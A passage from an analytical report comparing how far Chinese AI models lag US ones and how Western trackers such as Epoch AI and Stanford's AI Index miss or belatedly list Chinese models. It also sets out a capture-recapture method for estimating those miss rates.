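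Faulty hosting might explain a little of it. To keep private questions secret, testers often run Chinese models on other companies' servers instead of the developer's, and *How far behind are open models* warns that these servers sometimes run a model slightly worse than they should. Faulty hosting can't explain the V4 Pro result, because the US testers ran the model themselves and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores.

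| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and US models, 2023–2025, on the ECI | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models since January 2026, on the ECI | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, on public and private tests | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, on a changed set of tests | 6 months |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index | 2.2 and 3.4 months |
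| *How far behind are open models* | Open and closed models, on public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Open and closed models, on private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, on Artificial Analysis' Progress Index | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |

Most of these estimates are compatible once you account for differences between the tests. The short ones measure how soon a Chinese model catches up on widely used benchmarks, while the long ones come closer to measuring how soon it catches up on unfamiliar work, which matters more to most users. If private tests still double the lag, as they roughly did in the WeirdML team's data, Kimi K3.1 Pro would be about four to six months behind. This is a guess that only a private test of the model could confirm.

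The gap in everyday use might be even larger. The same team speculates that developers everywhere train on the kinds of tasks that make good benchmarks, while the big closed companies also learn from many more business customers. Users' votes suggest a smaller gap, though they reflect taste more than ability. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 tied with GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's text ranking as soon as it came out.

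Some widely quoted figures measure the gap in scores rather than in time. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap between Chinese and US models at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). In October the state-run newspaper China Daily put it at around 3% (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). A percentage like this depends on how hard the test is. V4 Pro scored 6% lower than GPT-5.5 on GPQA-Diamond and 44% lower on PortBench. As leading models approach the maximum score on a test, the percentage shrinks even if Chinese models are still as far behind in time.

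## How often do Western databases miss Chinese models?

Nobody seems to have published figures on how often Epoch AI's database or any other Western tracker misses Chinese models. The available evidence suggests that Epoch seldom overlooks the best-known open models for long, but often lists Chinese models late or without important figures.

### Absent, incomplete or late

A tracker can miss a model by leaving it out, by listing it without a compute estimate or a capability score, or by adding it only after people have drawn conclusions without it.

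It is hard to prove that a model is missing from a database, because it may be listed under another name. The best place to look for missing models is among large companies that publish little about their closed models. The table below checks six of these companies against the summer 2026 version of the table that Epoch AI publishes with its capability index (the ECI), and against the count of notable models from 2025 in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which uses Epoch's data.

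| Company | Language models in the capability table | Notable models in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Apparently none, only a video-understanding model | 3 |
| Baidu | Apparently none | 1 |
| Tencent | Apparently none | 0 or 1 |
| Huawei | Perhaps one, without a company name | 0 or 1 |
| iFlytek | Apparently none | 0 or 1 |
| China Telecom | Apparently none | 0 or 1 |

Stanford's chart lists 20 organisations, and the last five have one model each, so a company missing from the chart presumably had at most one model.

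Epoch's full database is larger than the capability table, which covers only models with benchmark results. For example, a compute chart in the AI Index, also drawn from Epoch's data, includes ByteDance's Doubao-pro and Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan. Tencent is the most suspicious gap. It released Hunyuan-A13B in June 2025 and Hunyuan 2.0, with 406 billion parameters, that December (Gülen, 2025, *Tencent releases Hunyuan 2.0 with 406B parameters*). At most one Tencent model counted as notable that year, though others may be in the full database without that label.

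Incomplete entries are easier to document. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI listed Z.ai's GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.6 with 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute each but no capability score. GLM-4.6 has since received a score of 141, with a range from 132.5 to 147.5, which is wide enough to include both DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's o3. GLM-4.5 still has no score. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results to calculate one, and presumably too few of the results Z.ai published for GLM-4.5 were on tests that Epoch uses. Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-480B had a score of 142.9 in the older table but has none in the newer one.

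Many of the newest Chinese models, including GLM-5.2, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.7-Max, have a score but no compute estimate. Epoch could fill some of these gaps. For example, its entry for GLM-5 has no compute figure, but Z.ai disclosed the model's parameter and training token counts, which give about 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual rule of thumb. The American models GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 also lack compute figures, and these gaps are harder to fill because their developers disclose less.

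Some entries lack even a company and a country. These include chatglm2-6b, from the family that topped C-Eval in June 2023, internlm-20b, from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, and "xiaoyi-deepresearch", which is probably Huawei's, since Xiaoyi is the Chinese name of its voice assistant. Anyone who filters the table for Chinese models will miss them without noticing. Google's PaLM 2 entries also lack a company and a country.

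Epoch also fills in and corrects older entries. DeepSeek-V3.2 had no compute estimate in December 2025 and now has one of 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The estimate for the original DeepSeek-R1 has fallen from 4.0 × 10^24 to 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Two analysts who downloaded the data six months apart could therefore get different trends for the same period.

### How Epoch's rules work for models documented in Chinese

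According to Epoch AI's documentation, a model must meet three conditions to enter its database. Reliable documents must establish that the model exists and is relevant to machine learning, it must include a component that learns, and someone must have trained it. A CAC filing shows that a service exists, but not that its developer trained a new model.

Epoch then marks a model as notable if it meets any one of six criteria, but a model documented only in Chinese can fail all of them.

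| Criterion | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| More than 5,000 citations | Many commercial models have no paper to cite, and new models haven't had time to collect citations |
| Training cost above $1 million, or 1% of the costliest model's if that is more | Without parameter and token counts, nobody can estimate the cost |
| More than one million monthly active users | The company may report only registered users, or users of an app that has run on several models |
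| State of the art, usually on a recognised benchmark | The model may lead only among Chinese models, or on a ranking that Epoch's staff don't follow |
| Historical significance | The evidence comes from later papers, reviews and textbooks, which may ignore Chinese-only work |
| Staff discretion | Staff have to know about the model |

Epoch's benchmark criterion does not require a test to be in English. Epoch recognises a benchmark if it has at least 100 citations, at least ten submissions from three or more research groups, or a publication at a reputable peer-reviewed venue. C-Eval should qualify because many groups have submitted results to it, so ChatGLM2 had a fair claim to the state of the art when it led GPT-4 there in 2023. SenseTime's "No.1 in China" would not support such a claim unless its model also beat the foreign ones.

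The user criterion should be easy to apply to the biggest apps. Doubao has hundreds of millions of monthly users, and Beijing's city government reports the figure in English. It is harder to decide which version of the model those users should count toward.

The cost criterion is the least favourable to Chinese developers because the threshold rises with the cost of the most expensive model, which is usually American. Epoch estimates that Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. If cost is roughly proportional to compute, a later model needs about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to reach 1% of Grok 4's cost. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5 would meet this threshold. GLM-4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2 and MiniMax-M2 would not, although each probably cost well over $1 million to train. These three models can still qualify in other ways, but the cost criterion is harder to meet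 for developers that train good models cheaply. The Grok 4 estimate is speculative, so the real threshold could be much higher or lower.

Some omissions are deliberate. When a model family includes many sizes or checkpoints, Epoch prefers the version that used the most compute and adds others only if they are notable themselves, so a missing 2-billion-parameter Qwen model is usually not a mistake.

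### How Epoch finds new models

Epoch AI's staff follow the news, benchmarks and releases from important laboratories. They also use literature reviews, conference papers, existing datasets and suggestions from readers. Epoch AI says it also runs a weekly automated search for new models through Google's API.

This process should work well for models from DeepSeek or Moonshot, which publish in English and make news abroad. It probably works much worse for a model that a state-owned company announces only on WeChat, because Google's index includes few WeChat posts. A provincial list of new filings wouldn't help much unless somebody knew to look for it.

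Epoch aims to add the most prominent models within days, though on another page it promises major models "within two weeks", and it warns that less prominent ones can take months. Its database had 3,545 models in June 2026. Coverage is best for language and vision models since 2018 and probably worse for specialised fields such as audio. This could affect coverage of a company like iFlytek, whose main business is speech technology.

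In a study of training compute based on data from 7 January 2025, Epoch AI said its coverage "may still be worse" for Chinese models, despite a focused effort to improve it. Its staff found it harder to discover models through Chinese documents and websites, but they believed the problem was limited among frontier models.

That belief is plausible for open models, since developers who want people to download their best models have every reason to advertise them, but it is less convincing for closed ones. Tencent began running its Yuanbao chatbot on a trillion-parameter flagship model in February 2024. That model might have been among the ten Chinese models with the most training compute, but nobody could tell without knowing how many tokens it was trained on. Epoch's study used a rolling top ten for China and another for the rest of the world, so one missing model would change the trend only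 a little, but several missing closed models could make Chinese compute look lower than it was.

The study started with 2,361 models and kept the 2,233 that had both a date and a compute estimate. Of these, 485 (22%) came from China. That percentage covers only the models Epoch had found. If Epoch had found 90% of other countries' models but only 70% of China's, China's true share would have been about 26%.

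### Why the number of filings is the wrong denominator

Dividing Epoch's count of Chinese models by the number of CAC filings does not measure Epoch's coverage. There were 302 filings at the end of 2024, and Epoch had 485 usable Chinese models a week later, which would put coverage at an impossible 161%.

Dividing Epoch's entries by the number of filings doesn't measure Epoch's coverage, because filings count services, while Epoch's entries are trained models, including research models from before the filing system existed. Using the 1,245 filings of October 2026 might produce a believable percentage, but it would still be meaningless.

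### How to measure a miss rate

To calculate a meaningful miss rate, researchers first have to decide which models the database should contain. In September 2025, Tencent's Hugging Face page listed 59 models, several of which generate three-dimensional objects. If every upload counted, Epoch's miss rate would be very high, and researchers would learn little from it about the models they care about.

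A more useful population would be language models that companies or institutions based in mainland China released in 2025 and trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. Epoch uses that threshold for "large-scale" models, and Alibaba used about that much compute to train Qwen-7B in 2023. A researcher would also need a rule for updates, such as counting a new version only if it has a new base model or a large amount of extra training. Closed models without a compute estimate would need a separate category, because leaving them out would exclude many of the models that databases are most likely to miss.

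The next step is to draw a random sample from sources that don't depend on Epoch. The CAC registry, Chinese leaderboards, stock-exchange documents and model-sharing sites can all supply candidates. The researcher then has to remove services that only call or lightly adapt an existing model. Sampling separately from famous developers, smaller companies, universities and state-owned firms would show whose models Epoch misses most often.

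A random sample of 100 models would be enough for a rough but useful estimate. If Epoch lacked 20 of them, the true miss rate would probably be between 12% and 28%.

Matching names takes more care than the arithmetic. Tencent's 混元 can be Hunyuan, HY or Hy in English, and Baidu's models and Z.ai also go by more than one name. Fudan University's *From Technology Race to Multidimensional Game* (2026) cites an Arena result that lists ByteDance's Seed 2.0 as "Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview", which a search for "Doubao" would miss. The researcher should also compare developers, release dates and parameter counts before recording a model as absent.

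Finally, the researcher would record whether each model was absent, incomplete, late or outside Epoch's rules. Judging lateness requires saved copies of the table, for example from 30, 90 and 365 days after each model's release. Epoch's data is free to download, so anyone could start saving a copy every week.

### Estimating the total from two lists

A complete list of Chinese models may never exist, but two incomplete ones can be enough for an estimate. Ecologists use the same method to count fish. They catch some, mark them and release them, and then see how many of the next catch have marks. The formula is:

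N = n1 × n2 / m

Here n1 and n2 are the numbers of models on the two lists, m is the number on both, and N is the estimated total. Suppose Epoch has 60 Chinese models from a given year, a Chinese researcher has 50, and 40 are on both lists. The estimated total is 60 × 50 / 40 = 75. Epoch found 40 of the researcher's 50 models, or 80%, so its 60 models are probably about 80% of the total. Together the lists contain 70 different models, so an estimated five are on neither list.

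Missed name matches make the estimated total too high. If the researcher failed to recognise eight of the 40 shared models, m would be 32 and the estimate would rise to 94. Epoch's apparent coverage would fall from 80% to 64% even though its database hadn't changed.

The formula also assumes that being on one list doesn't make a model more likely to be on the other. This is false for AI models, since everyone lists DeepSeek-R1 and few list a provincial telecom company's model. In the next example, 40 of the 100 models are famous.

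| Models | True number | Epoch's list | Chinese list | Both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Obscure | 60 | 20 | 15 | 5 | 60 |
| All together | 100 | 60 | 55 | 45 | 73 |

Putting all the models into one calculation gives an estimate of 73 when the true total is 100, which makes Epoch's coverage look like 82% instead of 60%. Estimating the famous and obscure models separately and adding the results gives the correct total. Real models don't divide so neatly into these two groups, so separate estimates would reduce the bias but not remove it.

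The estimated total could also be too high if Epoch relied mostly on English sources and the other list mostly on Chinese ones, because the overlap would then be unusually small. The second list must also not copy from Epoch, because every copied entry would make Epoch's coverage look better than it is.

### What happened to Stanford's national counts

The AI Index uses Epoch's data to compare countries, so the misses matter beyond Epoch's website. The 2026 edition counts 50 notable American models in 2025, 30 Chinese ones and five South Korean ones. Stanford HAI warns that the dataset is not a census and that Epoch keeps adding older models. The counts come from a snapshot taken on 12 February 2026, only six weeks after the year ended. *Inside the AI Index* (2026), Stanford HAI's short summary of the report, turns them into the statement that the United States "still produces more top-tier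 AI models".

Fudan University reports that earlier editions counted 61 American and 15 Chinese models for 2023, and 40 and 15 for 2024. The 2026 edition counts 30 Chinese models for 2025, but also reports that the number of new models fell in every major region. If that includes China, the revised counts for 2024 must be at least 31 Chinese models and 51 American ones. The apparent doubling of China's output from 15 to 30 would then come from comparing the old count for 2024 with the new count for 2025.

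| Notable models in 2024 | Previous edition | Implied by the 2026 edition | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 40 | At least 51 | At least 28% |
| China | 15 | At least 31 | At least 107% |

This change is the closest we have to a measured miss rate. If late additions explain all of it, the previous edition included at most 15 of 31 notable Chinese models, or 48%. But Epoch also changed its definition of "notable". An older definition on its website requires only 1,000 citations and has no cost criterion. The new cost criterion may have made some Chinese models notable that were already in the database, and saved copies of the full table would show how many.

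The American lead of 50 models to 30 in 2025 is therefore less certain than it looks. It would disappear if Epoch's coverage of Chinese models were 60% as complete as its coverage of American ones. If the 2025 counts grew by the same minimum percentages as the 2024 counts, the next edition would list about 64 American models and 62 Chinese ones. The actual growth will probably be smaller, because a change of definition affects the counts only once.

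OpenAI accounts for 19 of the American models and Alibaba for 11 of the Chinese ones, so a different rule for counting versions could change either country's total considerably. Sources also differ on which country a model belongs to. The AI Index credits a country if at least one author works at an institution based there, so a joint model can count for two countries. Epoch's compute study counted a model as Chinese if at least one of the organisations behind it had its headquarters in China. A model from Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing could therefore be Chinese in one analysis and American in the other.
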